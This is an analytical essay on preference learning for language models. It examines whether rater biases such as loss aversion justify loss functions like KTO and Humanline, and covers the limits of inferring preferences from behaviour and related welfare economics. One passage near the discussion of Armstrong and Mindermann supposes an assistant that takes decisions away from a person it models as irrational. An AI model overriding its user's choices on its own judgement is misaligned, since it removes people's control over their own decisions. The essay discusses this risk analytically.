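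A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. Most raters averaged below 1, so their judgements had at least some structure. Raters below the median ratio gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

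The 13 points are the gap between the two groups, although the paper's summary presents them as the effect of filtering. If each group supplied half the ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Panels of the more consistent raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts behind the 18.6%, so it is unclear how the percentage relates to these counts.

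More seriously, the ratio compares scores for different prompts, which may deserve different scores. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals range from mild to horrific. One rater scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 90, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If the expected variance is 900 for both, the ratio is about 0.01 for the first rater, who barely distinguishes the prompts, and 0.9 for the second, who does. Filtering by this measure could discard careful raters and keep those who object to everything on a theme. This would also help explain why the "consistent" raters found the prompts more harmful.

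Even a better measure of consistency wouldn't show which raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, although the developer may have meant something else. Dropping inconsistent raters therefore changes the training target, here towards a stricter view of harm. A developer who does this needs a reason to prefer the new target. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered data and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

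### Inattention and better models of noise

A simpler explanation for the inconsistencies is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and vary with wording and content. The researchers also couldn't predict inconsistency from raters' demographics, politics or psychological traits, which counts against the idea that an identifiable group of bad raters is responsible. But people who pass an attention check can still stop concentrating when scoring a greeting. Inattention remains a plausible explanation for the non-attitudes in PRISM, and it would justify handling those ratings in much the same way.

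Another objection is that developers can already handle this with a richer noise model that has separate parameters for each rater and item. Such a model handles non-attitudes well, since a comparison with a rationality parameter of 0 has no effect on the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four kinds of response call for different treatment, and that the errors they found tend to go in one direction. That tendency alone doesn't defeat the objection, because a richer model can include a term for it, but the developer would still have to decide whether to subtract that term.

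Constructed preferences are harder for noise models to handle. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts can reasonably count as having a weak preference for A. But the percentage depends on which contexts the developer includes, and that choice can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a rater picks A 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another. If three quarters of the questions use the first wording, she picks A 75% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model with β at 1 scores A higher by 1.10. If three quarters use the second, she picks A 45% of the time, and the model scores B higher by 0.20.

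Developers can detect such cases fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend an "unsure" option and, for important datasets, alternative wordings of 10 to 15% of the items. For constructed preferences, they advise asking better questions. In the surgery example, that could mean giving the rater both the survival rate and the mortality rate. She might then settle on an answer that holds under either wording, but the developer would have helped her form that preference.

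## Does a loss that works show that the bias is a value?

Anyone who thinks that raters often have no settled preference is unlikely to accept loss aversion as one. A supporter of building biases into training can reply that KTO and Humanline are based on human biases and train good models, and that copying the biases shouldn't help if they were only errors.

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

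1. Losses shaped like human biases train better models than other losses.
2. They do so because the shape matches how people judge text.
3. If a loss works because it matches a bias in people's judgements, the bias is part of what people want.
4. Training should therefore serve the bias.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue for the first two claims, though they say the match with human biases only partly explains the success. Someone who wants training to serve the biases needs to defend all four claims.

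A loss function can work well without matching anything about people. Its bend may be a setting like the learning rate, which engineers choose because the model trains well with it. Much of the evidence also comes from tests such as school mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on how people feel about losing.

Even if a loss really matched how people judge, that wouldn't show that the bias is a value. Knox and colleagues learned better reward functions by assuming that people judge behaviour by regret, but this doesn't mean that people want regret.

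### KTO's weights

KTO can express loss aversion by giving undesirable outputs a larger weight (λ_U) than desirable ones (λ_D), but the two weights are equal by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the defaults unless they said otherwise, so loss aversion in the weights does not explain why paid workers preferred KTO's answers to DPO's. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also uses equal weights. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, describes KTO's losses as asymmetric in a way that reflects loss aversion, but the formula only allows this asymmetry, and the default weights do not produce it.

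When Ethayarajh and colleagues tuned the weights, they generally got the best results by favouring gains. They recommend keeping

(λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U)

between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 100 desirable and 1,000 undesirable examples and λ_U at 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. To reproduce the median loss aversion from 1992, a developer would need a ratio of 1/2.25, or 0.44, and would set λ_D to 4.4.

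They found the range by trial and error. On an unbalanced mixture of three public datasets, a ratio of 4:3 worked best whichever kind of example was scarcer. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged answers, 1:1 worked best. Their explanation is that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones. They add that a developer who wants to prevent toxic outputs may do better by weighting losses more heavily.

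That advice is sensible because toxic outputs do harm, and a developer would have the same reason to follow it even if every rater weighed gains and losses equally. The weights also have a purely practical use. *SLIME* (2026) describes them as a way to handle data with far more examples of one kind than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues used them this way after discarding 90% of the desirable examples for a Llama-7B model. They set λ_D to 13.33 to restore the 4:3 ratio, and the model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data.

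### Changing the curve

The shape of a loss can matter. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried an offline version of PPO that replaced learned rewards with +1 for every preferred output and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. They took this as a sign that a loss with the right shape can make up for very crude feedback.

They then changed KTO one feature at a time, using each version to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In the rows that change λ_D, λ_U stays at 1.

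| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| KTO with default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Curve concave everywhere, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| No preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |

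The scores come without margins of error, so the small gaps may mean little. The large gaps need an explanation, but loss aversion is unlikely to be it. KTO's logistic curve treats gains and losses of the same size equally, rising by 0.23 for a gain of 1 and falling by 0.23 for a loss of 1. Replacing it with DPO's loss-averse curve lowered KTO's score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH.

Halving λ_D gives undesirable outputs twice the weight of desirable ones, which is close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman measured. The BBH score fell to 30.5. Doubling λ_D lowered the BBH score less but the GSM8K score more. Equal weights were best on both tests, but on a third, a coding test, both changes raised the score by about a point.

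A supporter of building biases in can still point to diminishing sensitivity, a part of prospect theory that does seem to have helped. People's value curve flattens for large losses as well as large gains. KTO's curve does too, but DPO's doesn't flatten for losses.

The straight line shows why a loss that helps training is weak evidence of what people want. A person with a straight-line value function is neutral about risk, which economists regard as reasonable for small sums. As a training loss, a straight line has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making undesirable outputs ever less likely. This probably explains why the model's reasoning collapsed. The straight line's 6.1 on BBH is not evidence that people shouldn't be neutral about risk, and likewise the curved version's 52.6 is not evidence that they should be averse to it.

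### Why a curve that levels off helps

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an explanation of their own that doesn't depend on how people feel about losses. They prove that KTO's update shrinks towards zero as an output's implied reward becomes very large or very small. The strength of the push on an output is proportional to

σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz))

where z is the output's distance from the reference point. This is 0.25 at the reference point. With β at 0.1, a desirable output 50 nats below the reference point gets 0.0066, less than 3% as much. With DPO's curve in place of KTO's, the push is proportional to 1 − σ(βz), which rises from 0.5 at the reference point to 0.99 for the same output.

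Suppose a rater marks a page of gibberish as desirable by mistake. The model gives gibberish a very low probability, and training on the other examples lowers it further. KTO's loss levels off for such examples, so the mistaken label soon has almost no weight, while the version with DPO's curve gives this example the most weight. Statisticians also use losses that level off to limit the influence of outliers, without claiming anything about anyone's attitude to risk.

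This protection may also lead KTO to neglect examples that are correct but hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore advise using DPO when preference data contains little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when it contains a lot of both. If KTO worked because people are loss-averse, cleaner labels from the same people would be no reason to switch to DPO.

Other researchers have reached nearly the same loss without any psychology. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, were worried that DPO only requires a preferred output to gain on the rejected one, so training can make both less likely. Their loss, APO-zero, sets a direction for each:

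−σ( β · log-ratio of the preferred output ) + σ( β · log-ratio of the rejected output )

On paired data, KTO with equal weights and a reference point of 0 is the same loss as APO-zero plus a constant, because 1 − σ(−u) equals σ(u). *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which considers APO-zero for generating speech, describes it in terms of bounded losses and shrinking gradients. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) presents KTO as binary classification, in which the model learns to separate good outputs from bad ones. Good results with the formula aren't evidence for prospect theory over these accounts, since all of them describe much the same formula.

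KTO's moving reference point is one remaining difference, and fixing it at 0 lowered scores by about four points on each test. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the reference point "exists purely to control the loss saturation", meaning where the curve levels off, and that developers can set it to 0 when they have already fine-tuned the model on the same desirable examples. Their explanation weakens the argument a supporter could make from the lower scores, that judging from a reference point matters.

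### Does KTO's advantage hold?

The argument also assumes that losses shaped like human biases train better models. The usual evidence is that KTO outperforms DPO, but this is an imperfect test because DPO also meets the definition of a human-aware loss.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared DPO with a paired version of KTO on four datasets, using the same prompts and the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the models on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, and averaged the scores over training. On both editions, KTO did better on the two datasets where a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, had written the preferred answers. DPO did better on the two where a judge had chosen between existing answers. Some of the gaps were small, the smallest being 0.15 points.

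Their explanation would fit this pattern. KTO tends to make preferred outputs more likely, which helps only if those outputs are better than what the model already writes. In one of the datasets where DPO did better, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the preferred answers. The same property could explain why KTO can work without the usual fine-tuning on good examples. Loss aversion can't explain the pattern, because KTO had the same curve and the same weights on all four datasets.

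*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares the two losses on GSM8K at four model sizes, keeping the other training settings the same. The scores are percentages.

| Model size (parameters) | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 billion | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 80.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter scores are low mainly because the models didn't put their answers in the required format. In a separate experiment at 1.5 billion parameters, Li trained models with DPO and 19 alternatives, including KTO, five times each. None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO. But the test was so strict that even the best alternative's 4.1-point lead over DPO didn't count as significant, so it could have missed a real advantage of a few points.

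Li also gave every loss the same learning rate, as did D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually needs a rate two to ten times higher than DPO, so both comparisons may understate what KTO can do. (Their own main experiments used DPO's rate for both losses, and KTO did well anyway.)

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares eight losses, including APO-zero but not KTO. Each was tuned separately, over at least six values of β and four learning rates. The paper concludes that, after tuning, all the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter model won 19.0% of comparisons after DPO and 17.3% after APO-zero, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with a smaller model,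 DPO scored 91.2% and APO-zero 92.6%.

Whether a loss compares two outputs or scores each one separately mattered more. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the four losses that compare outputs did better than the four that score them separately, which include APO-zero and KTO. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate scoring keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already ranks correctly, using capacity it could have used for harder pairs. ORPO did best overall on the 8-billion-parameter model. It has no reference model, so it lacks the baseline that human-aware losses use to define gains and losses.

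These experiments used fixed datasets of pairs, so they don't test KTO's ability to learn from single labelled outputs. But they make it hard to say that a loss closer to prospect theory generally trains a better model. KTO's lead depends on the data, model size and tuning.

### Humanline on mathematics

Humanline improved three different losses, so its benefit doesn't depend on KTO outperforming other losses. If it works because it imitates the way people distort probabilities, it should help most when people judge the outputs.

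Liu and colleagues also tested Humanline on mathematics, where a program rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. They drew answers from the policy once every 64 steps, taking 64 times as many each time, so the total was the same as if they had drawn new ones at every step, but most of the data was out of date. Ordinary GRPO then did significantly worse. With Humanline, the model solved 59.3% of MATH500 problems, give or take 1.9 points, the same as the fully online model.

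The clipping range was the same as for instruction following. A program that checks an answer against the correct one doesn't overestimate the chance of unlikely outputs, so there was no distorted perception for the range to match. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human utility seems irrelevant here, but reply that the result may be partly due to reasoning still being expressed in language, a human abstraction.

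The reply has some merit, since a model's mathematics does consist of sentences of a kind that people write. But the theory is about how an observer perceives a model's possible outputs, and the checking program doesn't have a distorted sense of probability just because people invented the language. Clipping also works on tasks without language, such as the simulated robots and Atari games on which PPO's designers first tested it. A simpler explanation for all these cases is that old data can pull the policy in unhelpful directions, and clipping limits how far any one token can pull it.

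Even on instruction following, clipping contributed less than syncing, which regularly copies the policy's weights into the reference model. Without syncing, Humanline did no better than ordinary offline training. Once syncing was added, clipping closed the rest of the gap.

The details of syncing fit a technical explanation better than the intended one, that it reflects people's changing standards. On instruction following, Liu and colleagues synced at every step and could wait up to four steps without losing performance. On mathematics, syncing at every step made training collapse, and they needed to wait 12 to 24 steps. They also got worse results when they copied the weights just after an update instead of just before it, although no user could notice a difference of one training step.

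In the instruction-following experiments, a reward model scored the answers for online training, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. Human biases could have affected these experiments only through the data used to train those two models.

The resemblance between human biases and useful losses may still be more than a coincidence. People also learn from unreliable feedback, and they may make fewer mistakes if they give less and less weight to extreme signals, much as KTO does with mislabelled examples. This is speculation, but if it's right, it undermines the inference from a useful loss to a human value. The bias would help people learn what is good, too, without being part of what they want.

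### Evidence that would support the inference

To show that a loss works because it matches people, researchers would have to measure the bias in each rater's judgements of text. Liu and colleagues raise the related question of whether the parameter for probability distortion should be personalised.

An experiment could measure a rater's loss aversion by showing her the same change in both directions. She would rate how much better a plain answer gets when a helpful example is added and, on another occasion, how much worse the fuller answer gets when the example is removed. If the addition raises her rating by 1 point and the removal lowers it by 2, her loss aversion for this kind of change is 2. Repeating this over many answers would give a figure for each rater, which might be far from the 2.25 for money.

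The researchers could then train three models for each rater: one with her measured loss aversion, one with equal weights and one with another rater's loss aversion. If raters were generally happiest with the model that used their own figure, and if the benefit grew with their loss aversion, the best explanation for the loss's success would be its match with people. Mathematics would serve as a control, because a rater's loss aversion shouldn't predict which weights produce the most correct answers.

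Such a result would show that catering to the bias makes raters happier with what they read. But in Liang and colleagues' experiment, false claims also made simulated shoppers happier until they found out what they had bought. To show that the bias is a value, researchers would still have to tell each rater how loss aversion had changed the answers she received and ask whether she wanted that change.

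## Can choices alone tell a preference from a bias?

Asking raters about their own loss aversion is slow, and developers already have large records of raters' choices. It would be convenient if they could tell from a large enough record whether the loss aversion is a preference or a bias.

Suppose a woman refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the bend in the value curve and keep only the median loss-aversion factor of 2.25. Her refusal then has at least two explanations:

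- She values money in proportion to its amount, but when she decides, she mistakenly counts losses 2.25 times over.
- A lost dollar really does matter 2.25 times as much to her as a won dollar, and she decides correctly.

Either way, she acts as though the bet were worth ½ · 150 − ½ · 2.25 · 100 = −37.5, so she refuses. The two explanations also predict the same choice for every other bet, because they use the same formula. But an assistant acting for her should accept the bet if the extra weight is a mistake, since the bet earns $25 on average, and decline it if losses matter that much to her.

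Accepting 100 such bets would earn her $2,500 on average, and she would lose money overall only if she won fewer than 40, which has a probability of 1.8%. An assistant that always declined would almost certainly leave her with less money than one that always accepted. Yet if each loss hurts her separately, the 100 bets are worth −3,750 by her own values. If only the final total matters to her, they are worth about 2,487, because an overall loss is so unlikely.

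Someone could also offer her the 100 bets as a package. Her choice would indicate whether she counts losses one at a time or only in total, but it wouldn't show whether counting them that way is a mistake.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases:

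behaviour = p(R)

The planner corresponds to the model of the rater. The factor of 2.25 belongs in p if the woman overweights losses by mistake, and in R if losses matter more to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. No developer will ever know that much, and more data can't add to it. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

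An assistant also can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. The human's behaviour can't rule out that reward function, because it is compatible with all of them.

Other ambiguities in learning rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best. If a perfectly rational person's choices leave her reward unclear, an observer can watch her in more environments. Neither point helps when a person's rationality is unknown.

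Two accounts of what someone wants may make the same predictions, but an assistant has to act on one of them, so the ambiguity matters even if no data could resolve it. In most sciences, such an ambiguity would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, makes the comparison with physics, where you can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions.

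### Why simplicity doesn't help

Choosing the simplest explanation of what people do does not rule out absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, and three absurd explanations are extremely simple by this measure. The table applies them to a rater who always picks the more confident answer.

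| Planner | Reward | What the rater would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she picks and never errs |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she picks and always errs |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and picks confident answers anyway |

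An example with invented numbers shows why these explanations are so simple. Suppose the shortest program for her behaviour is a million bits long. Applying a planner to a reward produces the behaviour, and the code to do that might take another 100 bits. So any planner and reward that fit her need at least 999,900 bits, because otherwise adding those 100 bits would give a program for her behaviour shorter than the shortest one. Now take the shortest program for her behaviour and add an instruction such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does, and take the action with the highest reward". If that instruction takes 200 bits, the fully rational explanation needs at most 1,000,200 bits, which is within 300 bits of the minimum for any planner and reward that fit her.

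A sensible explanation probably needs many more basic steps, because it has to specify how much of each choice comes from bias. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example of anchoring, a full account would include how strong the effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A person's behaviour doesn't determine these details, because people disagree about what counts as irrational and the same person may judge it differently at different times. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. The part about short programs assumes a programming language in which the basic steps are easy to write.

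Even without the conjecture, simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the correct reward and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer, but the person is now modelled as wanting the opposite of everything she wanted before. Even if the correct explanation were the shortest, this one would be almost as short.

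Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, and find that this doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but they argue that one could build other absurd explanations that split the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires.

### Assumptions that get around the theorem

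Choices can reveal preferences once someone adds assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. People must already share some of them, because they judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree.

Every method of learning from raters relies on assumptions of this kind. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters usually pick the better output, which rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners but also treats every consistent bias as a preference. Evans and colleagues assume a short list of possible biases so that they can correct for them.

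Asking raters to reconsider also requires an assumption. The theorem covers everything a person would do in any situation, including what she would say after an hour's thought. A developer who gives her considered answer more weight than her first assumes that people judge better after thinking. This is reasonable, but the two answers don't prove it.

An observer might also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice stays in a poker hand with strong cards that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair, though he is playing very confidently. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence. With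 a human brain, the observer would first need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

The choice of assumption affects how readily an assistant will overrule people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that maximises the reward of someone it models as irrational has a reason to take decisions away from her. That reason grows stronger as the assistant attributes more of her behaviour to error.

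Assuming that people are even somewhat rational is enough to rule out absurd explanations such as the anti-rational planner. The refused bet is harder because both explanations are plausible. Her loss aversion counts as a preference if we treat her as rational unless we know otherwise, but as an error if we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whether she wins it or loses it. Many people would accept both principles until they saw them conflict.

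### When the model of the rater is slightly wrong

Any model of the rater that a developer chooses will be somewhat wrong in its details. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much such errors affect the inferred reward. They measured the error in the model as the KL divergence between a person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and the error in the reward as the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

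In the worst case, a tiny error in the model makes the inferred reward badly wrong. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, Hong and colleagues can always construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from unlucky data. But the person has to depart from the model at exactly the actions the developer recorded, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

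Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

The constant c reflects how sharply the likelihood of the person's actions falls as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.4 on average, and halving the divergence halves that limit. The condition means, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes people turn away from it. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate won't make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

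Hong and colleagues' experiments fit the reassuring result. Some used simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too little about later rewards. Another used recordings of 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were experts would infer the wrong location for the pad. The inferred location became steadily more accurate as the researchers shifted their model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards one trained to imitate the real players.

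In the simulations from *Human irrationality*, observers inferred people's preferences far less accurately when they wrongly assumed people were rational than when they modelled the irrational behaviour correctly. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An observer who assumed she had seen both would conclude that the nearby reward was almost as good.

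These results encourage developers to improve their models of raters, but a developer can't measure the divergence in the formula by checking predictions. For example, the woman who refused the bet may be making a mistake when she gives losses extra weight. In that case, if a developer knew her true values and assumed that she acted on them, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that she accepts the bet 92% of the time (with money in units of $10 and β set to 1). She actually accepts it 2% of the time. But the developer has to estimate her values from her choices. The estimate will make losses matter 2.25 times as much as gains, and with that estimate the model predicts her choices perfectly.

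### Decisions that come out the same either way

Economists face the same difficulty when they judge pension and tax policies, and it turns out that some decisions don't depend on how they resolve it. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, turn the question into an explicit parameter. They suppose that people act on their ordinary utility plus a term v, which represents gains and losses from a reference point. A person's welfare is

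welfare = ordinary utility + π · v

where π is 1 if her feelings about gains and losses are part of what she wants, and 0 if they are a bias. Reck and Seibold treat π as a normative judgement. They don't estimate it from behaviour, which is the same under both values. They calculate the effect of a policy under each.

Reck and Seibold apply their analysis to retirement in Germany, where far more people stop working exactly at the official "normal retirement age" than financial incentives can explain. They interpret this as workers using that age as a reference point and counting any work beyond it as a loss of leisure. They simulated two reforms, each of which delays retirement by about four and a half months on average. One raises the normal retirement age from 65 to 66, and the other raises the pension bonus for each year of delay from 6% to 10.4%. In the results they presented in 2025,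 the changes in total welfare, in euros per retiree, were as follows:

| Reform | If loss aversion is a bias | If it is a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Higher normal retirement age | +7,600 | +8,700 |
| Higher bonus for delay | +8,200 | −500 |

Raising the normal retirement age helps whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference. If it is a bias, it has been making people retire too early, and a later reference point brings them closer to the age that suits them. If it is a preference, someone who works until 66 no longer feels that she has lost a year of leisure. The larger bonus has a clear benefit only if loss aversion is a bias, because it then offsets the tendency to retire too early. If loss aversion is a preference, people were already retiring when they wanted to, and the bonus pays them to work longer.

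The gain from a higher retirement age goes mainly to the state, which collects more contributions and pays out less. In practice, raising the age also cuts pension benefits. With that cut included, workers are worse off either way, losing about €2,400 each if loss aversion is a bias and €1,300 if it is a preference.

The agreement depends on other assumptions. Reck and Seibold leave out diminishing sensitivity, and their main calculation assumes that workers are loss-averse about leisure but not about income. They estimate that about 13% of the people who retire exactly at the normal age delayed retirement to reach it, as people reluctant to lose income would. If that share were much larger, raising the normal age could reduce welfare.

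People who give too little weight to gains can also behave exactly like people who give extra weight to losses, but the effect of moving the reference point would then have the opposite sign. Reck and Seibold prefer the usual interpretation because of psychological and brain research on how people react to losses. As expected from the theorem, they need evidence beyond people's choices to decide between the two interpretations.

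An assistant can use the same approach for bets. If a bet offers an even chance of losing $100 or winning a prize, the assistant should accept under both judgements when the prize is above $225 and decline under both when it is below $100. Reck and Seibold note that requiring both judgements to agree is equivalent to Bernheim and Rangel's rule of relying on choices only where those choices agree with each other. The judgements disagree about the $150 bet, so the assistant needs some further reason to choose between them.

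### Is loss aversion a mistake?

The oldest defence of caution is that money matters less the more of it you have. This can't explain the refused bet if the woman would refuse it however rich she was. Her refusal implies that a dollar is worth at most two thirds as much to her after a win as after a loss, which would leave her $250 poorer than a win would. If that holds at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar falls by at least a third with every extra $250. These shrinking values add up to so little that all the money in the world would be worth at most 750 times what a dollar is worth to her now. She would have to refuse an even chance of losing $750 or winning a billion. Defending her refusal therefore requires some reason besides the diminishing value of money. The economist Matthew Rabin published the general form of this argument in 2000.

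Standard decision theory supports treating the refusal as an error, because it recommends the option with the highest average utility (expected utility). In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) accept expected utility for giving advice but not for describing how people answer questions about risk. They propose correcting those answers with prospect theory, then basing the advice on expected utility.

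Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount but weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. An adviser asks her what sure sum is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. She sees only gains and says $50, which makes the utility of $50 half that of $100. The adviser then asks what chance of winning $100, and otherwise getting nothing, would be as good as a sure $50. If she now takes the $50 as her reference point, she sees a possible gain of $50 and a possible loss of $50, so she wants a 69% chance. That would make the utility of $50 0.69 times that of $100. Correcting for the extra weight on losses lowers the 0.69 to one half, which matches her first answer. In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their correction removed the discrepancy between these two kinds of question. They recommend it when the adviser can't discuss the inconsistencies with the person,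 and developers can't do that for most recorded ratings either.

Their result is good evidence that prospect theory describes how people answer, but weaker evidence about what people want, because a correction can make two answers agree without making either of them right. In *Merely Means Paternalist*, Thoma (2023) argues that this kind of debiasing is problematic even if expected utility is the right standard and prospect theory describes people correctly. She doubts that prospect theory's utility function measures what its users intend, and criticises the method for imposing risk neutrality.

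The main argument on the other side is that losses hurt. *Rabin's Paradox*, an online discussion, describes someone who hates gambling and gets very upset when they lose. They turn down a bet with a small expected profit and accept one with an enormous profit, and neither decision is irrational once their distress is taken into account. An assistant that accepted the $150 bet for such a person would have ignored how upset losing would make them.

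This defence depends on how people feel after losing, which they may predict badly. Reck and Seibold describe a 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues, which found that people expect losses to hurt more than they do. If the woman does this too, she is making a mistake by her own standards and would presumably want to know. Reck and Seibold also say that more recent research suggests the pain is real, though people can reduce their loss aversion by regulating their emotions. An assistant would need evidence of how upset its own user was after past losses, which her refusals don't provide.

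The philosopher Lara Buchak defends some caution without relying on feelings. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities, and not only about their average. For a bet with two outcomes, her theory gives

value = worst outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) · (better outcome − worst outcome)

where r is a function that reflects how much weight the person puts on the chance of doing better. If r(p) = p, the formula is just expected utility. If r(p) = p² and money has a constant value, the refused bet is worth −100 + 0.25 · 250 = −37.5. That is exactly the figure that loss aversion gave, but this person doesn't mind losses in particular and, on Buchak's view, makes no mistake.

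Choices can distinguish Buchak's kind of caution from loss aversion. Adding $100 to every outcome makes the choice one between a sure $100 and an even chance of $250 or nothing. Someone with r(p) = p² values the gamble at $62.50 and takes the sure $100. Someone who is only loss-averse sees no losses, values the gamble at $125 and takes the gamble. But whichever option the woman chose, a critic could still call her attitude a bias.

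Buchak's theory also allows someone to refuse one bet and accept a hundred. With r(p) = p², the package of 100 bets is worth about $1,800, because a bad total is very unlikely. Most people face many small risks over a lifetime, which weakens the case for refusing the single bet. If the woman thinks of it as one of those risks, it barely affects her worst prospects, and she has little reason to refuse it even if she is cautious. The case for refusing is stronger when the bet stands alone or when she can't afford to lose $100.

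### How general is loss aversion?

A developer should check that raters are loss averse before deciding whether loss aversion is a mistake. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that current evidence does not support the claim that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Gal's doubts began in 2003, when he repeated the mug experiment. He got the usual result, but his participants hardly seemed to care about the mugs, and he began to suspect that they kept what they had out of inertia.

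Inertia could also explain the refused bet, because refusing changes nothing. One test would be to enter the woman in the bet by default and let her withdraw. If she stays in, her earlier refusal probably came more from avoiding a decision than from disliking losses. She may also have been using a shortcut. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* reports that people use simple strategies, such as avoiding the worst outcome, more often when doing so costs them little.

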